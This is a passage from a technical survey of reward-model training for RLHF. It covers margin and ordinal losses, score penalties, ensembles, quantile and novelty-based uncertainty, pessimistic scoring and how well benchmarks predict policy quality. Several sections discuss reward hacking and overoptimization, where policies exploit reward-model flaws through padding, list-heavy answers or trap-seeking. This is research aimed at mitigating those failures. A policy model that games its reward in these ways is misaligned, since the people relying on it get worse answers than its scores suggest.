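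They built the three losses into DPO rather than training a policy on each of the three reward models. The resulting DPO policies won 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. Their PPO policy and their best policy both learned from a reward model trained with the scaled loss, so those runs don't show what the loss contributed.

### Estimating strength without strength labels

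Many preference datasets record which response was preferred but not how strongly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, estimated preference strength by training ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaging their margins for each pair. On their validation data, a set of dialogues from Anthropic, GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of the pairs with averages near zero and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average, which suggests that many of their labels were wrong.

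The researchers then used the average as *m*. Their printed formula puts *m* outside the sigmoid function, where it would have no effect on training, but the text makes clear that they meant it to go inside. For a suspect pair, a negative *m* nearly eliminates the training signal. One pair of answers about studying for a test had an average of −5.86, which reduces the signal at a margin of 0 from 0.5 to 0.003.

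The margin term improved the reward model's accuracy, though only slightly on the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences, where margins were already wide. The researchers also trained policies using PPO without a KL penalty. Late in training, KL divergence rose fast and erratically under both the ordinary reward model and the one with only the margin term. Correcting the labels steadied the training, as KL divergence rose steadily under the three reward models for which the researchers had flipped or smoothed suspect labels. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with any of the modified reward models clearly more harmless than the ordinary model's policy, with smaller gains in helpfulness. The margin term may have contributed to those gains.

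The same paper reports that a reward model separates a policy's responses less clearly once training has shifted them. Its remedy, MetaRM, needs no new labels. Each update first takes a trial step that widens the score gaps between the policy's own responses. It then computes the ordinary loss on old labelled pairs at the trial weights and applies the resulting gradient to the original weights. This gives more influence to labelled pairs whose gradients also separate the new responses. The paper reports that policies kept improving for three to four rounds on dialogue and summarization. One risk is that the trial step widens every gap, including those between equally good responses.

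Chittepu and colleagues get strength from a simpler question. A labeller sees two preferences, A over B and C over D, and says which is the stronger, even if the prompts differ. The loss is

−log σ(stronger pair's margin − weaker pair's margin),

where training treats the weaker pair's margin as a fixed number. Otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing the weaker pair. With margins of 1.2 and 0.7, the pressure on the stronger pair is 0.38, compared with 0.23 under the ordinary loss. The weaker pair's margin can grow without limit and destabilize training, so the researchers clip it to a fixed range.

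The formula suits a reward model, but the main experiments use it inside DPO. They compare six losses on a 3-billion-parameter policy, with six seeds each. Win rates against ordinary DPO are based on a reward model's scores, and a check with a second, independent reward model ranked the losses in the same order.

| DPO loss | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Win rate against ordinary DPO | AlpacaEval win rate |
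|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin term from ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Scaled by ratings | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, all equally often | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The loss with by far the highest accuracy came third in win rate, and the loss that produced the best policy didn't improve accuracy. The large accuracy gain probably didn't come from information about preference strength. Accuracy rose slightly when the researchers replaced the comparisons with coin flips, which suggests the gain came from the sampling scheme and its many weak preferences. The scaled loss matched the margin term on accuracy but trailed it by almost 8 points in win rate, the reverse of what the RewardBench scores in *HelpSteer2-Preference* would suggest.

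In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged the preferences, and all methods trained on only 5,000 pairs. The random-pair version won 62.2% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, while the margin term won 56.9%, again with almost no gain in accuracy. On AlpacaEval, the two scored too closely to tell which was better.

Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, take the margin from the reward model itself. Their reward models judge role-playing dialogue and keep the layer that generates text. The act-adaptive margin is

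*m* = text-prediction loss on the rejected response − text-prediction loss on the preferred response,

so *m* is large when the model finds the preferred response much the more natural of the two. A small extra loss keeps the model able to write in character. As printed, the text-prediction loss is a sum over the whole response, which would give a long rejected response a large *m* whatever its quality. Averaging over its length would avoid this.

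With about 4,600 to 4,900 labelled pairs per model, agreement with human judges rose from 56.5% to 65.0% on consistency with a character's background, and from 55.1% to 61.5% on attractiveness. The extra loss raised these to 68.6% and 66.4%. The paper's headline 13-point gain also includes further training on unlabelled data. Policies improved on one of two benchmarks. On CharacterEval, training a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO on the ordinary reward model's choices raised its score only from 3.25 to 3.26, while using the reward model with the act-adaptive margin and the extra loss raised it to 3.58. On the Chinese half of the researchers' own benchmark, the ordinary reward model lowered the score from 3.87 to 3.76, and the new one left it at 3.87. These results cover only role-play.

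### Learning the thresholds

All these losses require someone to choose how far apart the scores should be, or to find a substitute for that choice. Another hand-set approach gives each grade a soft label, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for the four grades from "significantly" to "negligibly" better. The best margins are then 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Afsharrad and colleagues object that such numbers don't come from a model of how people grade, and that developers must retune them whenever the grading scale changes.

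Their alternative is ordinal regression, an established method for ordered categories. The margin lies on a line that thresholds divide into intervals, one for each grade, and training learns the thresholds along with the reward model. If a grade lies between a lower threshold *a* and an upper threshold *b*, then

P(grade) = σ(*b* − margin) − σ(*a* − margin),

and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the grade that the labeller chose. Differentiating gives the pressure towards a wider margin:

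σ(*b* − margin) + σ(*a* − margin) − 1.

This pressure is zero in the middle of the interval and negative above it. The table shows it for invented thresholds at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3.

| Grade | Interval | At margin 0 | At margin 1 | At margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.89 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.44 | 0 | −0.74 |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 0.77 | 0.50 | −0.32 |
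| Much better | above 3 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

For the top grade, the loss is the same as the margin loss with *m* = 3. For every other grade, it shrinks margins that grow too wide, which the margin loss never does. It also uses ties, by bringing the scores of equally good responses closer together.

The paper also tests an "all-threshold" loss, which adds up a penalty for each threshold. A strong preference with a margin of 0 is on the wrong side of three thresholds, so it gets a larger total penalty than a slight preference with the same margin. Neither loss fixes the scale of the scores. Once the model places every pair in its correct interval, scaling up the scores and thresholds by the same factor can keep lowering the loss. Training therefore needs an extra penalty to stay stable, and the size of the margins depends on that penalty.

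On several benchmarks, the ordinal losses matched or beat the hand-set ones, and the predicted grade was within one step of the labeller's about 85% of the time. This test is lenient, since predicting a tie when the labeller chose "slightly better" passes it. The paper focuses on the reward model, so the effect on a policy remains an open question.

### Penalties that hold scores down

A penalty on the size of scores may or may not restrain margins. For the two scores in a pair,

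*r*₁² + *r*₂² = ½(*r*₁ + *r*₂)² + ½(*r*₁ − *r*₂)².

The first term on the right depends on the pair's overall level and the second on its margin, so penalizing each squared score limits both. With a penalty of 0.01 × (*r*₁² + *r*₂²), the loss is lowest at a margin of about 3.4, even for a pair whose label is never in doubt. Raising the coefficient to 0.1 lowers that margin to about 1.6. Penalizing only the squared sum fixes the level but doesn't limit the margin, since scores of +50 and −50 incur no penalty. *BaseReward* (2025), which trains a reward model for images and text, tried a penalty on the squared sum at several strengths and left it out of the final recipe.

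Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on whether limiting margin growth helps a policy, in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*. They found that ordinary training leaves the length of the output weights at about 1 and widens margins by moving the representations of preferred and rejected responses further apart. They attribute errors on unfamiliar text to this growing separation, and counter it with batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization.

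The paper defines the penalty as the square of the batch's average score. That penalty would push every score in the batch by the same amount, leaving the margin within each pair unchanged. But the gradient given in the paper is proportional to each response's own score, which matches a penalty on individual squared scores, and that penalty does shrink margins. Anyone who reuses the method should check which version the code computes.

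To test it, the researchers trained reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on 51,200 pairs labelled by ArmoRM, their gold reward. They measured accuracy on familiar prompts with responses from familiar language models. They measured Kendall's τ on new prompts with responses from new models. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

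| Loss | Accuracy, familiar | Kendall's τ, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0% | 0.587 |
| Hinge, with no pressure beyond a set margin | 84.9% | 0.569 |
| Scores divided by their joint size | 82.7% | 0.528 |
| Extra terms that widen margins | 84.5% | 0.556 |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | 85.4% | 0.611 |

In all four reward models tested, widening the margin further worsened the ranking of unfamiliar responses and the sum-to-zero penalty improved it, though in one model the gain was below 0.001. Accuracy on familiar pairs barely differed between the two.

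Hong and colleagues then used RLOO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy twice, once with an ordinary reward model and once with a regularized one. The gold reward stopped rising in the second half of training with the ordinary model but kept rising with the regularized one. The likelier explanation is that the regularized model ranks unfamiliar responses better. A smaller score range could also delay overoptimization, because it strengthens a fixed KL penalty, but the proxy reward covered a similar range in both runs, roughly two points.

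A larger experiment used 8-billion-parameter reward models and a public set of synthetic preference data. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval was 8.41% with the ordinary reward model and 9.02% with the regularized one, a difference smaller than the expected sampling error of about one point for 805 prompts. Response length changed clearly, falling from 2,180 to 1,337. The comparison is complicated because the ordinary reward model was another team's published checkpoint. The KL penalty also restrained the regularized model's policy more, because the KL weight was the same for both but the regularized model's scores covered about two points during training, against about six for the ordinary model.

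Overall accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs with subtle differences, barely changed between no penalty (70.1%) and the strongest penalty (70.0%), even though accuracy on hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7% and accuracy on easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%.

These experiments support the idea that restraining scores can delay the point at which a policy stops improving. They are weaker evidence about margins, because the paper doesn't report its reward models' margin distributions.

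A narrower penalty targets only the gaps that should be zero. *reWordBench* trains a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. This roughly halved the accuracy lost to altered inputs on RewardBench's hard chat pairs, and also helped with alterations very different from paraphrasing. A language-model judge preferred policy outputs obtained with this reward model to those obtained with an ordinary one in up to 59% of cases.

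### A new loss needs new baselines

Changing the loss changes the margins of a well-fitted reward model, even if the data stays the same. Suppose labellers split 90 to 10 on one pair of responses and all call the difference "significant", while on another pair they split 70 to 30 and all call it "slight". With Llama 2's values for the margin term and the soft labels above, the best margins are as follows.

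| Pair | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10, significant | 2.20 | 5.08 | 2.20 | 1.82 |
| 70 to 30, slight | 0.85 | 1.43 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

The margin loss makes the first margin 2.3 times as wide and the second 1.7 times as wide, though the labels contain the same information. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 5.08 implies 99.4% agreement, but the true agreement is 90%. The scaled loss does not change the best margins as long as annotators on both sides have equally strong preferences, but it changes which pairs a real model fits well.

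An alarm set under the old loss is therefore useless under the new one. Suppose it triggers when the average margin drops below 1.5. After a team adopts the margin loss, its reward model could lose half of its real discrimination without triggering the alarm. A team that stops using the margin loss would get a false alarm immediately. Either team can fix this by scoring the frozen pairs again with the new reward model and setting new limits from the results. Multiplying the old limits by a single number won't work, because the two margins in the table grew by different factors. The KL weight and any score filters need the same review.

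### Matching the loss to the cause

| Diagnosed cause | Change to the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller score scale | None | A margin term would enlarge the scores without improving the ranking |
| Responses closer in quality | None, or an ordinal loss with ties or a paraphrase penalty if tied pairs still have wide gaps | Both draw equal responses together |
| Close representations | A correction for representation distance | It strengthens the signal from near-identical pairs |
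| Noisy labels | Flipped or smoothed labels, with or without an ensemble margin | The margin term alone didn't steady PPO |
| Divided labels | Soft labels set to the share of votes | The best margin then reflects the real split |
| Unfamiliar responses | A penalty on individual scores, alongside fresh labels | It improved ranking on new prompts and new models |

The table omits the margin term and the scaled loss because they suit a more specific fault, in which the reward model's margins for strong preferences are hardly wider than its margins for slight ones. The scaled loss is safer when the developer needs to interpret margins as log-odds. The margin term has better results in trained policies, but those results come from DPO.

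Neither is a good substitute for the distance correction. In the earlier example of a close pair and a distant one, even if the close pair's weight were tripled, the distant pair's margin would still grow about 33 times as much as the close pair's.

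## Combining margins with uncertainty estimates

A reward model may have learned a margin of 3 from thousands of similar comparisons or extrapolated it from a few unrelated ones. The scores look the same either way, and changing the training loss doesn't add information about how much evidence supports them. Several methods estimate how reliable a score is, and these estimates affect how training should treat both small and large margins.

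### Four pairs and five reward models

One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same data from different random starting points. Where the models disagree, the data did not determine the answer. The table shows invented margins from an ensemble of five such models.

| Pair | Members' margins | Average | Standard deviation | What training should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
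| Large, certain | 2.8, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9, 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.16 | Use the margin in full |
| Large, uncertain | 6.5, 0.5, 5.0, −1.0, 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.1 | Discount it and get labels |
| Small, certain | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 | Treat the pair as a near-tie |
| Small, uncertain | 2.4, −1.9, 1.6, −2.0, 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | Learn almost nothing and get labels |

A policy trained on the average margin would respond equally strongly to the first two pairs, although the evidence for the second is much weaker. The third pair needs no correction, and normalization that enlarges its margin would do harm. The fourth has the same average margin as the third, but a few labels might reveal a clear winner.

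Dividing the average margin by its standard deviation helps to interpret a shrinking margin. If the average falls from 2.0 to 0.8 and the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the ratio stays at 4 and only the scale has changed. If the standard deviation stays at 0.5, the ratio falls to 1.6 and the ranking has become less secure.

### Divided people and missing data

Statisticians call the variation that would remain with unlimited data aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement among people belongs here. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data could reduce. For a choice between two responses, the two parts add up. If member *i* predicts that a labeller will choose the first response with probability *p*ᵢ, and *p̄* is the average of these predictions, then

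*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ.

The left side is the variance of one labeller's choice. The first term on the right is the disagreement the members predict among people, and the second is the disagreement among the members.

On the small, certain pair, the members' predictions range from 52% to 57%, so almost all of the total uncertainty of 0.248 comes from disagreement among people. The small, uncertain pair has the same total, but the predictions range from 12% to 92%, and disagreement among the members accounts for 0.120 of the total. Both pairs' predictions average close to 55%, but only the second average is likely to change much with more labels. On the large, uncertain pair, the average margin of 3.0 implies 95% agreement, but the members' average probability is 77%.

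This split is only as reliable as the members' margins. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models often give wide margins to pairs that people disagree on. Five members trained on the same labels could all make that mistake and appear certain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause. A 51% preference and a 99% preference can enter training as the same label, while soft labels preserve the difference.

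### Ensembles

To use an ensemble, a developer has every member score each response, then records the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The members' scores are comparable only if they share a zero point. Suppose one member scores a pair of responses 5 and 3, and another scores them 105 and 103. Both margins are 2, but the standard deviation of the first response's scores is about 71. The developer can avoid this problem by taking the standard deviation of the margins instead, or by penalizing the squared sum of each pair's scores during training.

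Five members give only a rough estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues put its relative error at √(2/(*n* − 1)) for *n* members, or 71% for five. Reducing the error to 20% would take 51 members.

Training full copies takes a lot of compute, so many ensembles share most of the network. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four designs that need less compute: separate output networks on a shared model, separate adapters (small sets of extra weights), dropout, and a Bayesian output layer, which replaces the single weight vector with a distribution of plausible ones. The models had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 273,000 pairs. No design was consistently best. Starting from a model already trained to score responses made a large difference for designs that kept the shared model frozen. The study did not train policies, so it can't show which design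 would protect a policy.

### Quantiles and conformal intervals

A quantile reward model predicts a range of likely ratings in a single pass. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds one from ratings of individual responses.

1. Train the model to output several quantiles of the rating. For the 90% quantile, the loss charges 0.9 per point when the prediction is too low and 0.1 when it is too high. The best prediction then has 90% of ratings below it. The median serves as the reward.
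2. Treat the gaps between neighbouring quantiles as intervals that should each contain an equal share of ratings. For each held-out response, find the smallest number of neighbouring intervals, taken where they are narrowest, that covers its true rating.
3. Find the number of intervals that is enough for 90% of the held-out responses.
4. For a new response, take the narrowest run of that many intervals. Its width is the uncertainty.

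Steps 2 and 3 are a form of conformal prediction, which uses held-out errors to set the size of a range. If new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the range covers the true rating at least 90% of the time on average, even if the original quantiles were poor.

The width of the range mixes both kinds of uncertainty. If raters split between 1 and 4 on a controversial answer, a well-fitted model predicts a wide range for that answer no matter how much training data it has. The quantile loss also doesn't force the range to widen on text unlike the training data.

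### Distance from familiar responses

Other methods measure how unusual a response is, regardless of its score. One measure is the distance √(*h*ᵀΣ⁻¹*h*), where *h* is the response's representation relative to a reference point and the matrix Σ describes how much familiar responses vary in each direction. A step of 6 units counts as 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, and as 12 where it is 0.5. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty of this kind, using the policy's responses from before reinforcement learning as the familiar ones. The Bayesian output layer in *RewardUQ* uses a similar formula.

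Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use prediction error to measure how novel a response is. They freeze the reward model and train a smaller network to predict its activations at an intermediate layer, using ordinary responses from the policy. The squared error on a new response is the measure of its novelty. The method reverses an exploration technique in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching states it predicts badly.

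The second network works best when it is not too accurate. In tests on school mathematics, versions with a training error of about 0.13 led to final accuracies of 78% to 80%, while versions with errors of 0.24 to 0.28 led to 81% to 82%. The researchers attribute this to the more accurate networks also predicting unfamiliar responses well, so that those responses no longer stood out.

### Pessimistic scores

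Uncertainty affects the policy only if training or selection uses it. The usual method is to lower uncertain scores:

pessimistic score = estimate − *k* × uncertainty,

where *k* sets the strength of the penalty. This can reverse a ranking, as in the following invented example.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 5.0, 4.5, 5.5, 0.5, 4.5 | 3.4, 3.6, 3.5, 3.3, 3.7 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.5 |
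| Average minus one standard deviation | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Average minus 0.2 × variance | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.5 | 3.3 |

Response A has the higher average score, but B is higher on every pessimistic score. Four of the five members score A higher, so if the fifth is wrong, choosing by a pessimistic score means rejecting the better response.

Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't affect ordinary best-of-n, but it can change the choice when scores are penalized for uncertainty. If every score shrinks to 40% of its size, the standard deviations also shrink to 40%, but the variances shrink to 16%. With *k* still at 0.2, the variance rule gives A 1.47 and B 1.40, so A wins again. A novelty penalty has the opposite problem, because it stays the same size and outweighs the smaller scores. Yu and colleagues avoid this by normalizing both quantities. With a variance penalty, a developer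 has to choose *k* again whenever the reward scale changes.

Hahami and colleagues derive a value for *k* from the KL penalty. They imagine an adversary that can make the reward distribution worse but pays for each departure from the reward model's own estimate. With λ as the price, the resulting score is

−λ × log(average of e^(−score/λ)).

It approaches the ordinary average when λ is large and the lowest score when λ is small. For normally distributed scores, it equals the average minus variance/(2λ), so *k* would be 1/(2λ). The paper recommends this simpler version for small ensembles. For convenience, it sets λ to the weight of the policy's KL penalty.

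For response A, when λ is 1, the exact formula gives 2.06 and the simpler one gives 2.0. When λ is 0.05, the KL weight that Razin and colleagues used, the exact formula gives 0.58 and the simpler one gives −36, far below any member's score. The paper acknowledges that the simpler version is too pessimistic at small λ. It also allows separate weights for pessimism and the KL penalty, which seems necessary in practice.

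In the optimistic version of the same framework, averaging over the uncertain reward without an adversary adds variance/(2λ) to the score instead of subtracting it. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify a penalty. The argument for a penalty is that optimization selects overestimated responses more often than underestimated ones.

### What ensembles did for policies

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against ensembles of five proxies, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels. They compared single reward models with the average of the ensemble's scores, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

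In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxy reward models improved the final gold reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization with noisy labels, but the two pessimistic scores did not. In PPO, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later achieved similar gold rewards with three output layers on one shared model and with three full models.

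Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. For each task and model size, they pretrained five language models from different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models. These were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with the largest averaging 71.4% on a summarization task (standard deviation 0.8 points). Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

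Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked best. In best-of-n summarization, the outputs they selected beat the original policy on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. Pessimistic scoring added little here, since the plain average was usually at or near the top and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives.

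Some failures persisted even in the most varied ensembles. About 8% of answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but the share rose to roughly 50% during training. Summaries doubled in length in one task but became shorter and contained fewer numbers in another that rewarded factual consistency. The ensemble members all rewarded these features, so the failures could not be detected from disagreement among them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between better and worse responses but underestimate it far from the training data.

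Adding reward models to an ensemble doesn't remove the error they share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, half of it shared. Averaging five models lowers the variance to 0.6, and no number of models can lower it below 0.5. The spread between models reflects only the half they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as independent errors average out, the policy converges to the one that is optimal for the reward models' shared, biased reward.

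### Calibrated intervals in GRPO

Pan and colleagues use their intervals to correct GRPO's normalization. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good, concise answer scores 8, while a padded one that the reward model can't judge well scores 20. The group of four averages 9, so normalization gives the concise answer −0.15 and the padded one +1.66.

Their method converts each interval's width into a noise variance and subtracts the average noise from the group's variance. What remains is the signal. The new weight of a response is

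signal / (signal + its own noise) × (score − group average) / √signal.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the padded answer and 1 for the other three. The padded answer's value falls from 1.66 to 0.40, which greatly reduces the harm. But the good answer still gets −0.22, because the group average still includes the spurious score of 20. If the padded answer's noise were 14, the estimated signal would be zero and the model would learn almost nothing from any of the four answers. The same would happen on many prompts if the gaps between scores shrank but the intervals didn't.

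(As printed, the formula divides the full width of a 90% interval by 1.645. For a normal distribution, the half-width is the right quantity, so the printed version doubles the noise estimate and loses the signal sooner.)

The abstract reports less reward hacking and better policies, but the experiments presented cover only offline prediction. The researchers compared their uncertainty method with twelve others. For each method, they took the half of the test responses it was most certain about and measured how much of the variation in ratings the method explained.

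| Dataset | Random half | Ensemble | Best other method | Quantile method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 36% | 40% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 63% | 77% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 88% | 96% | 99% |

The new method led narrowly on all three datasets. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests in policy training to future work and note that severe changes in the policy's responses could make the intervals unreliable.

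If errors are normally distributed and the reward model starts to overrate a new style by one standard deviation, a 90% interval of unchanged width covers the true rating 74% of the time. At two standard deviations, coverage falls to 36%. Detecting this problem requires new ratings.

Selection weakens the intervals' coverage guarantee even if the policy hasn't changed. Suppose 5% of responses have true ratings below their intervals. With 64 independent candidates, there is a 96% chance that at least one has a true rating below its interval. Best-of-n is more likely to pick that response because its score is too high.

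### Penalizing unfamiliar answers in best-of-n

Yu and colleagues tested their novelty penalty on up to 512 answers per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the novelty measure only on GSM8K, but also applied it to harder mathematics and to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of candidates, then at 512.

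| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Novelty penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. This required the reward model's own features. When the second network learned to predict a random network's output instead, accuracy at 512 candidates was at most 74.9%.

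On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked best. The penalty may have helped there partly by favoring ordinary, correctly formatted answers. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and didn't follow the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place and raised a correct answer in the right format from 976th to first.

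Yu and colleagues also prove that, for normally distributed responses and linear rewards, their method eventually beats ordinary best-of-n by an increasing amount. The proof assumes that the reward model errs only on unfamiliar features. A preference for long answers throughout the training data would violate that assumption, and the penalty wouldn't correct for it.

A novelty penalty can also make the opposite error and reject a good answer because it is new. An unusually elegant proof may be as far from ordinary responses as nonsense is. In policy training, the KL penalty already discourages unusual text, so adding a novelty penalty can penalize the same good answer twice. People could label a sample of the high-scoring responses that the novelty penalty rejects to estimate how often it rejects good ones.

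### A 93.6% reduction in a grid world

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports the largest figure in this literature, but its experiment uses an agent moving around a 10-by-10 grid rather than a language model. The goal is worth 10 points, and three traps each offer a misleading 4. An agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, visited traps 4,289.5 times on average, compared with 274 for the paper's method. Three established methods that limit risky actions or large policy changes did no better than DQN, with 4,301 to 4,367 visits.

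The method divides an action's estimated value by 1 + λ*U*, where λ here sets the strength of the discount. *U* combines disagreement among five value estimates with disagreement among three simulated annotators. Singha made one annotator's noise five times as large on traps as elsewhere, so the uncertainty signal partly marked the traps in advance. A test on a smaller grid without the annotators is more informative. Discounting by the value estimates' disagreement alone cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4, while measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting left them at 13.5.

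An agent can also avoid traps without reaching the goal. On the smaller grid, the full method's average true return was −4.0, the same as an agent would get if it used all 40 steps, losing 0.1 points on each, and never reached the goal.

Singha also ran experiments with simulated walking robots, but the discount doesn't transfer directly to language reward models because their zero point is arbitrary. Dividing a negative score brings it closer to zero, so greater uncertainty raises the score. With λ at 2, a response that scores −2 with no uncertainty stays at −2, while a response that scores −3 with an uncertainty of 1 rises to −1 and ranks higher.

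### Whether uncertainty gives an earlier warning

None of these studies tests whether uncertainty estimates can be used to detect a failing policy earlier or more reliably than margins can. *RewardUQ* lists margins among existing measures of uncertainty but leaves them out of its comparison. Pan and colleagues compare uncertainty methods with one another, and Yu and colleagues compare ways to select responses from a fixed policy.

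The closest evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who checked every 2,000 training steps how similarly their reward models ranked the policy's responses. Agreement fell during training, most of all with a weak KL penalty and between reward models with different pretraining. Disagreement therefore grows as a policy moves away from its starting point. The researchers didn't also track margins or test whether disagreement rose before quality fell.

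An ensemble could reveal a flaw sooner than shrinking margins do if its members score the flaw differently. In the earlier example, a flaw worth 3 extra points narrowed the gaps only once nearly every response had it. Suppose five members give the flaw bonuses of 6, 0, 5, −1 and 5. The average is still 3, but the standard deviation is 3.2, so the members disagree about the first flawed response, long before the gaps narrow. If all five give a bonus of 3, their disagreement never rises.

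Novelty measures could detect the second case if the flaw makes responses look unusual. They would also raise false alarms, because an improving policy writes responses its earlier version rarely wrote. Rising novelty is a good reason to label fresh responses, but it isn't enough by itself to justify stopping a run.

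## Testing whether a reward model will produce a good policy

An offline measure evaluates a reward model without training a policy. One example is accuracy on a standard benchmark, which takes about eight minutes to compute for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, according to Malik and colleagues. Researchers have checked several offline measures against trained policies. These measures can be used to identify badly broken reward models but rank decent ones poorly, so a short trial of policy training is still the better test.

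### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies for factuality, relevance and completeness. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions, with reward models saved at many stages of training. The reward models' accuracies ranged from 64% to 77% on factuality, 49% to 69% on relevance and 44% to 70% on completeness.

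This is weak evidence that high accuracy does harm. The policies were scored by three further reward models, whose accuracies (77.8%, 69.6% and 70.9%) were barely above those of the best models being tested. The comparison also included many reward models of moderate accuracy and few of high accuracy, so a moderately accurate one could easily have produced the best-scoring policy by luck. The reward models that produced the best-scoring policies gave more variable scores than the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, but less variable scores on factuality. This only partly fits the later finding by Razin and colleagues that reward variance speeds up learning.

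### A benchmark that predicts best-of-n but not PPO

For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues ran much larger tests, in which 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven test sets. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of its picks. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. They also tried answers from stronger models, but so many were correct that the picks revealed little about the reward models.

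They then used 17 reward models to train that same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The last two columns below cover different sets of tests, so they can't be compared.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
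| The same, but trained on flipped preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking from 16 answers, but they barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues call these reward models off-policy because they started from a different language model than the policy did. Elsewhere, the term describes response pairs. Among the reward models in the top row, benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points, with almost no effect on the policy.

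Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.72 between benchmark score and PPO result. Excluding the three models trained on flipped preferences, the correlation is about −0.72. The benchmark can therefore identify a reward model that has learned the wrong preferences, but among the other models, those with higher scores tended to produce worse policies.

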